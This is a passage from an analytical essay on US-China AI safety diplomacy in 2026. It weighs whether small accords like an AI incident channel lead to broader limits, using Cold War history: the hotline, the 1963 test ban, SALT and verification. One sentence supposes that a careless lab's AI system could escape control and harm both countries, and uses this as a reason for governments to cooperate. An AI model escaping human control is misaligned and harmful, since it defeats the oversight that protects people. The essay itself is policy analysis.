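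Whether narrow agreements lead to broader arms control may depend on the kind of limit proposed. Suppose the largest American model takes 100 units of computing power to train and the largest Chinese model takes 50. China would have reason to accept a cap of 120 units, which would let it more than double its computing power while the Americans could grow by only 20 percent. It would have reason to refuse a rule letting each side grow by 20 percent a year, because that would preserve the two-to-one American lead.

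Talks could also give away secrets. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said in Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?* that a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. More demanding agreements would reveal more. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* warned that every extra measure to reassure a rival may reveal something of strategic value.

But information can flow in both directions. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials believed the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. There is much to learn, since only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year, according to research by Concordia AI cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*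 (2026).

McGuire thinks Beijing mainly wants technology from these talks, and cites China's complaints at Geneva about export controls as evidence. The Los Angeles Times described a related fear that Beijing will win concessions by pleading that it is behind, as many in Washington now believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

Even without an explicit bargain, a government that wants calm relations might make such concessions. Bresnick (2026) worried in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that the Trump administration was giving up long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. He was writing about chip sales, but Beijing can more easily raise chips and safety together because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations. Still, the new American chip restrictions of November 2026 suggest that the September agreement had not brought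 China general relief from such controls.

Some evidence also suggests that Chinese interest in AI safety goes beyond bargaining. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that people he met at Chinese research institutes and technology companies raised the subject unprompted, contrary to what friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect. Concordia found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. This suggests real concern among researchers, but it is weak evidence of what China's leaders would concede.

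### Suspicion in Beijing

Many in China suspect that Washington is using safety as a pretext. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, the Korea Times reported. In July 2026, Xi called for AI to remain under human control but objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Washington has used national security to justify its export controls.

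Chinese officials have some reason for this suspicion. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American controls on AI technology partly to compute governance, the idea that AI can be controlled by restricting the hardware it needs. In its account, China gradually became the main target. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, quotes the American goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", although he sees the dialogue as a way out of the contest.

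McGuire's plan would do little to reassure Beijing. He recommends a dialogue confined to safety, together with a "maximum pressure" campaign that would extend the American lead from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. China would then have more reason to accept limits and to fear breaking them. But McGuire also reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. A Chinese official who read his plan might well conclude that American proposals for restraint are a trap, which is how Sullivan says Beijing sees them.

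### Describing an agreement modestly

Symbolic agreements create false assurance when people believe they do more than they do, so describing them accurately should prevent much of it. War on the Rocks, for example, says the September agreement may reduce the risk of accidental escalation but is not arms control. A senator who reads that has no reason to cut spending on cyber defence. The Korea Times column likewise calls only for each side to see what the other fears and how it is responding.

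Payne takes a similar view. He adopts Dodge's suggestion that if administrations made less of a public commitment to arms control, they would have less need to pretend when the results disappointed. Dodge also wants a "red team" to challenge the government's assumptions about a proposed agreement.

News of talks doesn't automatically reassure politicians. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Semafor quoted Blumenthal's warning alongside the views of two other senators. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, was open to talks but wanted details, and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported them. But the senators were reacting to a plan for talks, and an announcement of success by the two presidents might reassure politicians more.

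Describing the channel modestly also leaves some criticisms unanswered. It won't stop secrets from leaking when the two countries exchange testing methods, or stop a government from ignoring a violation to save the talks. The modest description may be hard to maintain, too. Supporters who present the channel as the first step towards arms control encourage the public to expect more from it, and leaders will get less credit at home if they describe it as a telephone line that might help in an emergency.

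## The case that agreements follow political change rather than cause it

On the politics-first view, small agreements mostly don't change what governments do next, although both their supporters and critics who fear false assurance assume they do. Governments sign when relations have already improved, when competition has become too expensive, or when both sides have come to fear the same thing. These conditions tend to produce small agreements first and larger ones later if the conditions last, so the small agreements can come first without causing the larger ones. For example, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both superpowers, and that fear alone might explain both the hotline and the test ban that followed in 1963.

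### Shallow and deep agreements

Governments keep most of their agreements, but this may not show that agreements work, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom explained in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties even when nobody threatens to punish them. Those scholars blamed most breaches on vague wording, lack of means or changed circumstances, and concluded that cooperation could grow without much enforcement.

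Downs and colleagues replied that there is a selection problem, because governments choose which agreements to sign. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A state gains little by breaking a shallow agreement, so it will usually comply without any threat of punishment. If most agreements are shallow, the overall compliance record will look excellent whether or not the same states would keep a deep one.

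They illustrated it with a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. The orchestras in her district have lost three quarters of their rehearsals but make no more mistakes than those in a neighbouring district, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues suggested estimating what a state would have done without an agreement from either its situation at signing or its earlier trend, and the choice can matter. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles, is on course for 1,400, and signs a cap of 1,200. The cap requires no cuts to its current stock, but it allows 200 fewer missiles than the country was on course to have.

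The SALT limits on offensive weapons look fairly shallow by both measures. The interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Both sides could still add submarine-launched missiles and improve the missiles they had. SALT II, signed in 1979, required real cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat noted that the treaty's limits closely matched what both sides already planned to build.

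Deeper agreements also need stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that would each set tariffs of 100 percent if they did not cooperate, and calculated how long one would have to withhold cooperation to make cheating unprofitable for the other. Two rounds of this punishment were enough to sustain a 5 percent cut in tariffs. Even permanent punishment could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because as cuts deepened, the temptation to cheat grew faster than the benefits of complying.

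The AI incident channel is about as shallow as an agreement can be, so even if both governments answered every call, that would be little evidence that either would comply with a cap on computing power. The November understanding on human involvement in major military operations may be just as shallow, since neither government has shown any wish to let software start a war.

Deep agreements have a more troubled history. Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the most violated. It allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

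The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race were deep too. START, the strategic arms treaty of 1991, cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent. But Downs and colleagues hesitated to count such treaties as deep cooperation between rivals, because the Soviet system that would have kept building weapons had disappeared. They pointed out that nobody would judge NATO's depth by comparing German behaviour during the Second World War with German behaviour afterwards. This argument is less convincing for the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, because Gorbachev signed it four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. Even then, his own change of policy had come before the treaty.

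Downs and colleagues accepted that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, but they thought further progress would depend on dealing with cases where states gain by cheating. They also argued that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined, particularly in trade.

### Gray's paradox as a claim about causes

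Gray's paradox, that arms control is available mainly when rivals least need it, also implies that political change comes before agreements. Gray examined the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the strategic arms talks from 1969 onwards, and argued that how well arms limitation succeeded had depended on the state of relations between the parties. He thought agreements could result from better relations but could not bring them about.

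Harold Brown, defence secretary when President Carter signed SALT II, reached a similar conclusion. According to Payne, Brown said the US–Soviet political relationship had driven the success or failure of arms control "much more than the other way around". His opinion carries more weight than a lifelong arms control critic's would, because he served in an administration that negotiated an arms treaty. But "much more" leaves room for arms control to have had some influence on the relationship.

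In an earlier book, *The Soviet-American Arms Race* (1976), Gray disputed the idea that the Soviet Union armed mainly in reaction to American programmes. He thought Soviet armament had many motives, so an American pause would not necessarily bring a Soviet one. Brown made the same criticism in 1979, observing that the Soviet Union built weapons whether America was building them or cutting back. If Gray and Brown were right, Osgood's GRIT would often fail, because it relies on the rival answering restraint with restraint.

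In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) applied Gray's argument to China and Russia. He wrote that the United States doesn't need arms control with Britain or France, but that China's nuclear build-up serves its aim of displacing American power, an aim it won't give up for the sake of stability. He favours keeping lines of communication open but expects that more dialogue would probably reveal further disagreements rather than narrow existing ones.

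The paradox is less of a problem for confidence-building measures such as hotlines. Rivals need a hotline most when relations are bad, and they can agree to one without giving up any weapons. Sibylle Bauer, a specialist in conventional arms control, suggests that arms control remains useful despite the paradox, perhaps because its role has expanded.

### When restraint lasts

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) introduced a collection of essays on international regimes, the sets of rules and expectations that Nye also studied. A single agreement may lapse as soon as one party's interests shift, but a regime is supposed to survive such shifts. Under a regime, a government may show restraint for decades because it expects others to do the same, rather than for a year because restraint happens to suit it.

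The political scientist Robert Jervis asked when rivals could form a security regime. He thought it required the great powers to prefer a regulated world to one in which each acts alone, and each to believe that the others also value mutual security. It also required that no major power believe expansion is the best way to make itself safe, and that all of them see war and the pursuit of security on their own as costly.

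Jervis's main example of a security regime was the Concert of Europe, the system under which the great powers moderated their rivalry after defeating Napoleon. Their restraint followed the war, which fits the view that agreements follow political change. Jervis did not think the superpowers of his own time had a security regime, because whatever rules they followed directly reflected their power and interests. Their shared wish to avoid nuclear war was not enough to create one, because either side could prevent a war by backing down, which might tempt the other to press for concessions.

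The United States and China hardly meet these conditions for AI. A government that believes it will be safe only if it wins the AI race is in much the same position as one that believes in expansion, and it won't want rules that stop it winning. But cooperation may be easier on runaway AI than on nuclear war, because caution on one side would not protect either country. If American laboratories were careful and Chinese ones were not, a Chinese system could still escape control and harm both. Fear of such an accident would give both governments a better reason to cooperate than fear of war did, provided they took the danger seriously.

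### What an agreement can change

Institutionalists, scholars who study how rules and organizations affect states, can accept most of this history but argue that an agreement may have effects of its own even if politics produced it. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane argued that governments can maintain a regime under less favourable conditions than they needed to create it. He had suggested in a 1982 article that this is because governments will want to keep a regime that gives them good information, partly through regular contact between their officials, even after the conditions that led to it have changed.

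Keohane wrote mainly about economic cooperation, and Jervis thought security regimes were harder to establish, but the argument that existing agreements make later ones easier to negotiate applies to both. Suppose relations between Washington and Beijing become good enough for a treaty on AI, but only for two years. If negotiators start from nothing and need three years, they will miss the chance. If an earlier agreement has left them with settled definitions and a tested reporting system, they might need only eighteen months and succeed. The earlier agreement would make no difference while relations were tense, but once they improved, it would determine whether the governments could finish a treaty in time.

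An agreement can also change who supports cooperation at home, though the effect could be small. Officials who run an incident channel have reason to defend its budget, and companies that have paid for a reporting system may want their rivals bound by the same rules. But a few dozen officials running such a channel would be a weak lobby compared with the firms and agencies that want to build more powerful AI.

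One early Cold War case supports the institutionalists. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023) studies three American attempts to manage nuclear risks with the Soviet Union. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other's aircraft fly over its territory, and the Soviet Union refused within two weeks. In 1958 both countries stopped nuclear tests while they negotiated a ban, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. The third attempt succeeded between 1964 and 1966, when the two countries settled a dispute over the sharing of American nuclear weapons within NATO.

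That settlement opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The settlement and the treaty shared a cause, because President Johnson badly wanted to reduce the risk of nuclear war and Moscow feared a West German bomb. But the settlement also resolved a dispute that had blocked the treaty, over American plans for a nuclear-armed NATO force. The Soviet Union would not accept the plans because the force might bring West Germany closer to having the bomb. The strictest version of the politics-first view, that small agreements never help produce larger ones, therefore seems wrong. However, the AI incident channel resolves none of the main disputes blocking limits on AI, such as the one over China's access to advanced chips.

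McDonnell concluded that rivals cooperate more readily when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, leaders take a long view, and cheating is hard to hide. An agreement to warn each other about AI accidents could meet these conditions fairly well, but a cap on the most capable models would immediately raise the question of which country it favors.

### The accords of 2026

The politics of 2026 could explain the AI accords even if earlier agreements had no effect. According to ChinaFile, the September summit launched the AI dialogue alongside new arrangements for trade and investment, so the tariff truce may have contributed as much to the dialogue as concern about AI did. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA's report *Warm embrace, fragile truce* described how much depended on the two leaders personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as they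 were both in charge.

Domestic politics may have mattered too. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei told CNA that Trump "desperately needed a win" after the Democrats took both chambers of Congress on 3 November. This could help explain the November understanding on military AI, but not the September channel, which came before the vote. On the Chinese side, William Yang of the International Crisis Group thought Xi's praise for diplomacy between leaders was also an attempt to persuade the wider American foreign policy community.

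If personal rapport produced the accords, they may not last once that rapport is gone. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, and that Beijing no longer knew whom in Washington to deal with. Yang expected relations to become more "tit-for-tat" once the new Congress met in January 2027. The tariff truce was due to expire the same month.

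Another possible cause of the accords is shared fear of AI agents and models such as Mythos. If so, we would expect the two governments to keep talking during a dispute over chips and to do more after the next serious incident. A dialogue that survived such a dispute without any new incident would be better evidence for the institutionalists.

### Rival predictions

The three positions lead to different expectations on five points. Few of their supporters have addressed all five, so some entries below are inferences from their general arguments.

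| Disputed point | Building-block theory | False assurance | Politics first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did earlier accords change later negotiations? | Yes. Negotiators reused channels, contacts and definitions. | Yes, for the worse. Leaders took easy successes and put off harder agreements. | Rarely. Both kinds of agreement came with better relations and stopped when relations soured. |
| Did they weaken vigilance? | No. Contact gave each side a clearer view of the other. | Yes. Governments cut defences or overlooked violations. | Not much. Military effort followed the perceived threat. |
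| Do channels work in a crisis? | Usually, and better with practice. | Often not, and officials who relied on them are worse off. | Only when both governments want calm. |
| Could the two sides verify later AI limits? | Yes, once joint technical work has produced the methods. | No, or not well enough to catch a determined cheater. | Perhaps. Governments accept intrusive inspection once relations allow it. |
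| Is there time? | Yes, if governments start now and keep adding steps. | No. Small agreements use up time that defences or real limits need. | It depends on politics. A shock or new leaders could bring limits quickly, without the small steps. |

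## Whether the hotline and the test ban led to limits on nuclear forces

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, banned most nuclear tests that August and signed the first limits on their strategic nuclear forces in May 1972. Supporters of the building-block theory often cite this sequence. Records of the negotiations make it possible to check how much the earlier agreements contributed to the later ones.

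### Comprehensive plans, 1946 to 1961

The United States and the Soviet Union began with broad plans. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take control of all dangerous atomic work, after which the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Neither government would accept the risk of acting first, and the talks failed.

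A broad disarmament treaty seemed closer in the mid-1950s. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (2011) found that the two sides were near agreement on the main terms by May 1955, but that the American government did not want a treaty. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called for complete disarmament. Two years later, as The Harvard Crimson reported, President Kennedy asked the United Nations for step-by-step progress towards the same goal, but neither speech led to a treaty.

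Evangelista's finding makes these failures weaker evidence that rivals should start small. If Washington did not want a treaty in 1955, a hotline set up in 1954 would probably not have produced one.

### How the dispute over inspections left out underground tests

Negotiations on a narrower aim, a ban on all nuclear tests, opened in Geneva in October 1958. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they talked. Declassified American records published in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) show how inspections became the main obstacle.

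Seismometers could detect a large underground explosion from far away, but could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake. The Americans and British therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet negotiators at first demanded a veto over each visit. They later dropped this demand, and the two sides then argued over how many visits to allow.

For years the United States usually asked for 20 on-site inspections a year, enough to sample about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. By early 1963 it was asking for 8 to 10, and Kennedy had authorized his chief arms control official to settle for 5. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3, and in March he told the British ambassador that he would not accept any more.

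A simple calculation shows why both sides cared about these numbers. Suppose 100 tremors a year go unidentified, some of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site of a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one site if there are ten secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 5 | 5% | 42% |
| 8 | 8% | 58% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

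Three visits would probably miss all ten tests in a series, while 20 would probably catch at least one. Inspectors with good intelligence could do better because they would not choose their visits at random.

The odds of catching a test also depend on how many earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. The US Air Force office that tracked foreign tests had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and its work was so secret that years passed before anyone found the error. If only 50 tremors a year had gone unidentified, three inspections would have had a 50 percent chance of catching one of ten tests, a better chance than five inspections would have had with 100 unidentified tremors. The overestimate may therefore explain some of the gap between the two governments' positions.

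Correcting that mistake might not have saved the full test ban, because Khrushchev distrusted inspectors, however few. He thought the West wanted to send in spies, and American leaders did hope that inspections would open up Soviet society. In his memoirs he added that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Conservative senators demanded a system that nobody could evade, so Kennedy had little room to ask for less.

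A ban that exempted underground tests avoided the problem, because each side could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water with its own instruments. President Eisenhower proposed a version in 1959. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered an atmospheric ban in September 1961, but Moscow had just resumed testing and said it would accept only a complete ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. A Hoover Institution history by the diplomat James Goodby says Moscow was also reluctant because it expected the Americans and British to be better at testing underground. In August 1962 Washington and London presented a full draft of a limited treaty, and the Soviet Union rejected that too.

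Khrushchev finally accepted the idea of a limited test ban on 2 July 1963. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, and their governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an association that records interviews with American diplomats. Western governments had long feared that a treaty without strict controls would set a bad precedent. The test ban provided for no inspections, and neither did the SALT agreements of 1972. The first US–Soviet treaty to let inspectors into missile bases was signed in 1987.

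### From the missile crisis to the test ban

The hotline owed more to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 than to any earlier agreement. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) recounts that the economist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, each suggested to American officials in 1958 that they set up a direct link with Moscow. Washington formally proposed one in April 1962, but the negotiations stalled. They moved quickly after the crisis, in which urgent messages had taken hours to get through. The United States made a proposal on 12 December 1962, and the Soviet Union accepted it on 5 April 1963. The Stanley Center (2020) describes the hotline as the first exception to the stalemate in arms control.

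There is little sign that Moscow's acceptance of the hotline helped the test ban. Twelve days later, on 17 April, Kennedy's senior advisers met to discuss testing and still saw no promising way forward. Negotiators could not have used the hotline to work on the treaty, because it began operating on 30 August, more than three weeks after the signing. Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev exchanged secret letters instead. Norman Cousins, an American editor, also met Khrushchev privately several times to look for a way past the dispute over inspections.

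Kennedy's speech at American University in Washington on 10 June is more likely to have helped. He asked Americans to reexamine their attitude towards the Soviet Union and announced that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt, and three weeks later he accepted the limited ban.

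The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a natural trial of Osgood's GRIT in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). Kennedy made a conciliatory gesture, the Soviet Union published his speech and stopped jamming American broadcasts, and Khrushchev announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The test ban and an American sale of wheat followed. Etzioni thought the process stalled in the autumn because West Germany objected, an election year was approaching and American officials worried that public hopes were too high. Matthew Bunn, writing for the Belfer Center, argued that Etzioni had missed further steps under President Johnson, when the two countries also reduced their military budgets, production of material for bombs and troops in Central Europe.

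Some popular accounts include the hotline among the Soviet replies to Kennedy's speech, although Moscow had accepted it two months earlier. The speech was also a weak signal in Kydd's terms, because Kennedy gave up little by making it. The nuclear powers had carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, and neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since that December.

Khrushchev had other reasons to want a treaty. The CIA's list included his quarrel with Beijing, concern about the spread of nuclear weapons, and hope for a calmer Europe, which would let him cut defence spending. Kennedy's speech may have affected when Khrushchev accepted a limited ban, but it does not by itself explain why he wanted one.

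Khrushchev also hoped that the treaty would lead to further agreements. In Moscow he asked for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet bloc, a freeze on military spending and a German peace treaty. The American and British negotiators listened politely and returned to the test ban. They feared that a non-aggression pact would divide NATO, because it might seem to accept the division of Germany. *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty: a missed opportunity for détente?* (Mastny 2008) raises the question of whether the treaty was a missed chance for a general relaxation of tension. The records give some reason to think so, but the case is hard to count as a success for the building-block theory, because the Western governments chose not to build on the test ban.

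### What carried over into later agreements

The agreements between 1963 and 1972 asked for very different things.

| Agreement | What it required | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Each side keeps the link working and delivers messages promptly to its leader | All weapons and tests |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water | Underground tests, unless debris crosses a border; the size of arsenals |
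| Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 | No nuclear weapons in orbit or on the moon | Missiles that only pass through space |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | Nuclear states do not hand over weapons, other members do not acquire them, and all negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race | The superpowers' own arsenals |
| Accidents agreement, September 1971 | Each side warns the other of nuclear accidents and of missile tests aimed beyond its borders in the other's direction | All forces |
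| SALT I, May 1972 | No more than two missile defence sites each, and a five-year freeze on missile launchers | Bombers and the number of warheads on each missile |

The test ban influenced later arms agreements most directly through its withdrawal clause. The White House knew the Senate would insist on a right to leave the treaty, for example if China began testing. Soviet negotiators refused any wording that mentioned nuclear explosions, possibly because it would suggest that Washington was pressing them to do something about China. After several days the two sides agreed that a country could withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardized its supreme interests. Nearly the same words appear in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and in both SALT agreements, so later negotiators did not have to settle that argument again. In 2002 the United States used this wording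 to leave the treaty on missile defences.

Some of the people who worked on the test ban also worked on SALT. Harold Brown, the future defence secretary, advised the American delegation at the test ban talks of 1958 and 1959 and later served on the SALT delegation, but the earlier talks had failed. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated the 1963 text, was still Soviet foreign minister in 1972, though he probably would have been without a test ban.

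The main arms control institutions were older than the hotline and the test ban, so those agreements did not create them. The United States set up its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961, and the agency's director later led the American SALT team. The hotline and the Non-Proliferation Treaty were both negotiated in an eighteen-nation disarmament committee that first met in March 1962. The role of these institutions supports the view that rivals benefit from permanent negotiating bodies.

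Some American officials expected one agreement to help bring about another. In February 1963, analysts at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubted that a test ban would do much to stop other countries getting the bomb, but they thought it would make further measures against proliferation much more likely to succeed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to the test ban in its preamble, but the treaty could not go ahead until the superpowers had settled their dispute over nuclear sharing in NATO, which the test ban had left unresolved.

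The link to the Outer Space Treaty is closer. On 20 September 1963, less than seven weeks after the test ban was signed, Kennedy told the United Nations that he accepted a Soviet proposal to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons in spacecraft. *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (Smith, 1963) described the Soviet delegates as delighted. The good feeling of that summer probably helped, and the test ban already covered explosions in space. But the ban on orbital weapons was shallow in Downs and his colleagues' sense, because neither country had much use for bombs in orbit.

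The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped bring about SALT by committing the superpowers to negotiate about their own weapons. On the day it opened for signature, 1 July 1968, Johnson announced that the two governments would begin talks on strategic missiles. Seven weeks later Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson called off the opening of the talks. They began in November 1969. By then the two countries had a hotline and three treaties between them, but these had not prevented a political crisis from delaying the talks.

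The accidents agreement and the agreement to improve the hotline both came out of the SALT talks, which were aimed at a larger agreement. This is the reverse of the order that the building-block theory predicts. The two delegations set up special groups to work on nuclear accidents and the hotline, and the governments signed both agreements in September 1971, while the main negotiations were still going on. The quick success may have encouraged the negotiators, but it settled none of the arguments about missiles.

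According to the Nuclear Museum, the State Department has acknowledged that the test ban had little practical effect on weapons development, but considers it an important precedent. The ban does seem to have been an important precedent for the wording of later treaties, but there is less evidence that it made either government more willing to limit its missiles.

### The hotline in use

The *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963) reserves the hotline for "time of emergency". Its designers chose a teletype, which sends typed messages, because they thought a telephone would encourage hasty or badly translated remarks. Leaders first used it in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Simon and Simon examined the 19 messages that Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, exchanged between 5 and 10 June.

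Neither side used the line during more than three weeks of rising tension before the war. Kosygin sent his first message about six hours after the fighting began. It contained a general wish for peace and nothing too urgent for an ordinary telegram. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials had drafted it in advance.

Later messages were more useful. On 6 June Johnson complained that the Soviet press was accusing American forces of fighting alongside Israel. Soviet officials checked with their naval crews in the Mediterranean and learned that the accusation was false. It disappeared from the Soviet media, though Kosygin did not tell Johnson what the crews had reported. Two days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson used the hotline to explain why American aircraft were heading for the area, since Moscow might otherwise have thought they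 were attacking Egypt. Kosygin passed the message on to Cairo and told Johnson he had done so.

On 10 June, however, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. The two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Johnson made no threat in return and assured Kosygin that Israel was about to stop, which it did. Simon and Simon credit the American response more than the hotline itself. They also point out that the hotline was faster than the diplomats who might have advised its users. A Soviet intelligence officer had been told to find out informally how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but the crisis had passed by the time he met his American contact.

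The episode suggests that the hotline was useful in itself, at least for explaining innocent movements that look hostile. The two sides used it in 11 known episodes during the Cold War. The next after this one was in 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, without effect. The AI incident channel may prove useful in the same limited way, but either government could also use it to make threats.

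The hotline may even have hindered closer contact. Two weeks after the Six-Day War, Johnson and Kosygin met in Glassboro, New Jersey, where Johnson suggested that they hold a summit every year. Kosygin refused, saying Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk. He probably had other reasons, but the hotline gave him a convenient excuse. Johnson also pressed him to limit missile defences, but Kosygin refused because he saw nothing wrong with defending Soviet cities.

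### What else had changed by 1972

Johnson's proposal of January 1964 offers a rough test of the building-block theory. With the hotline running and the test ban in force, he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the number and types of their strategic missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union, which then had roughly 100 intercontinental missiles against several hundred American ones, turned him down. A freeze would have made that gap permanent. By the end of 1969 it had more than 1,000, about as many as the United States, and was willing to discuss limits. Soviet parity can explain this change, but the hotline and the test ban cannot, because they were in place both times.

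Satellites removed another obstacle, the need for inspectors on the ground. The United States had begun photographing Soviet territory from space in 1960. SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could photograph, but not the number of warheads hidden inside each missile. Negotiators had used the same approach in 1963, when they narrowed the test ban to tests that each side could monitor from outside. SALT I's negotiators might have learned it from the test ban, but relying on satellites would have led them to it anyway.

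Missile defence was expensive, and many Americans doubted that it would work. President Nixon's system survived in the Senate on a tied vote in August 1969. The historian James Cameron argued in *The Double Game* (2017) that Nixon privately wanted nuclear superiority and accepted limits largely because Congress would not pay for it. John Maurer, in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), saw a more deliberate strategy, in which Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger used SALT to limit the number of missiles, where the Soviet Union was gaining, while America pressed ahead in quality. Both historians explain SALT by the military and political problems of its own time, without relying on the hotline or the test ban.

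Another rival cause is the settlement over Germany. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that German power was the central issue of the early Cold War and that the great powers had reached an unspoken settlement by 1963. West Germany would have no nuclear weapons, American troops would stay there, and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. The test ban was part of this arrangement because West Germany, by signing it, accepted a restraint on developing its own bomb. If Trachtenberg is right, political change came first, as Gray would expect, but the treaty also helped secure the settlement.

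The split between Moscow and Beijing gave the Soviet Union a reason to deal with Washington in 1963, and a stronger one after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. In July 1971 Nixon announced that he would visit Beijing, and within weeks Moscow invited him too. But Washington and Moscow had already announced the outline of a SALT agreement that May, so the visit may have sped up the final agreement rather than caused it.

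Together, these causes explain the timing of SALT much better than the agreements of 1963 do. Without the hotline and the test ban, the superpowers would probably still have begun serious talks on missiles around 1969, though they would have had more to draft. The building-block theory fits the agreements reached between 1963 and SALT, particularly the Outer Space Treaty, better than it fits the limits on nuclear forces.

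### China and the missing comprehensive ban

On 31 July 1963, the Chinese government denounced the test ban as a fraud. It called instead for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons and for a conference of all the world's heads of government. It believed the treaty's sponsors meant to keep their own bombs while preventing China from building one.

China had good reason to think the treaty was aimed at it. Kennedy's advisers saw the treaty as a way to put pressure on China's nuclear programme or at least to isolate Beijing, and they had considered military action. Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev might join the United States in acting against the programme, but he showed no interest. Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador at a reception that the treaty would make it possible to call Beijing to account when it held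 its first test. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and never signed the treaty.

China therefore first experienced nuclear arms control as one of its targets. This may help explain the suspicion of arms control that McGuire reports among Chinese strategists. It also shows that a narrow agreement can improve relations between two rivals while making a third country less willing to join a broader one.

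The test ban did not lead quickly to the full ban its drafters had wanted. The signatories promised in the preamble to seek an end to all nuclear tests, but both superpowers went on testing underground. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons, because it made underground tests routine. It also removed the fallout that had frightened the public and driven the campaign for a ban. Governments signed a comprehensive test ban treaty only in 1996, 33 years later, and it has still not entered into force. The United States and China have signed it but not ratified it.

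## Whether rules for ships and troop movements led to arms reductions

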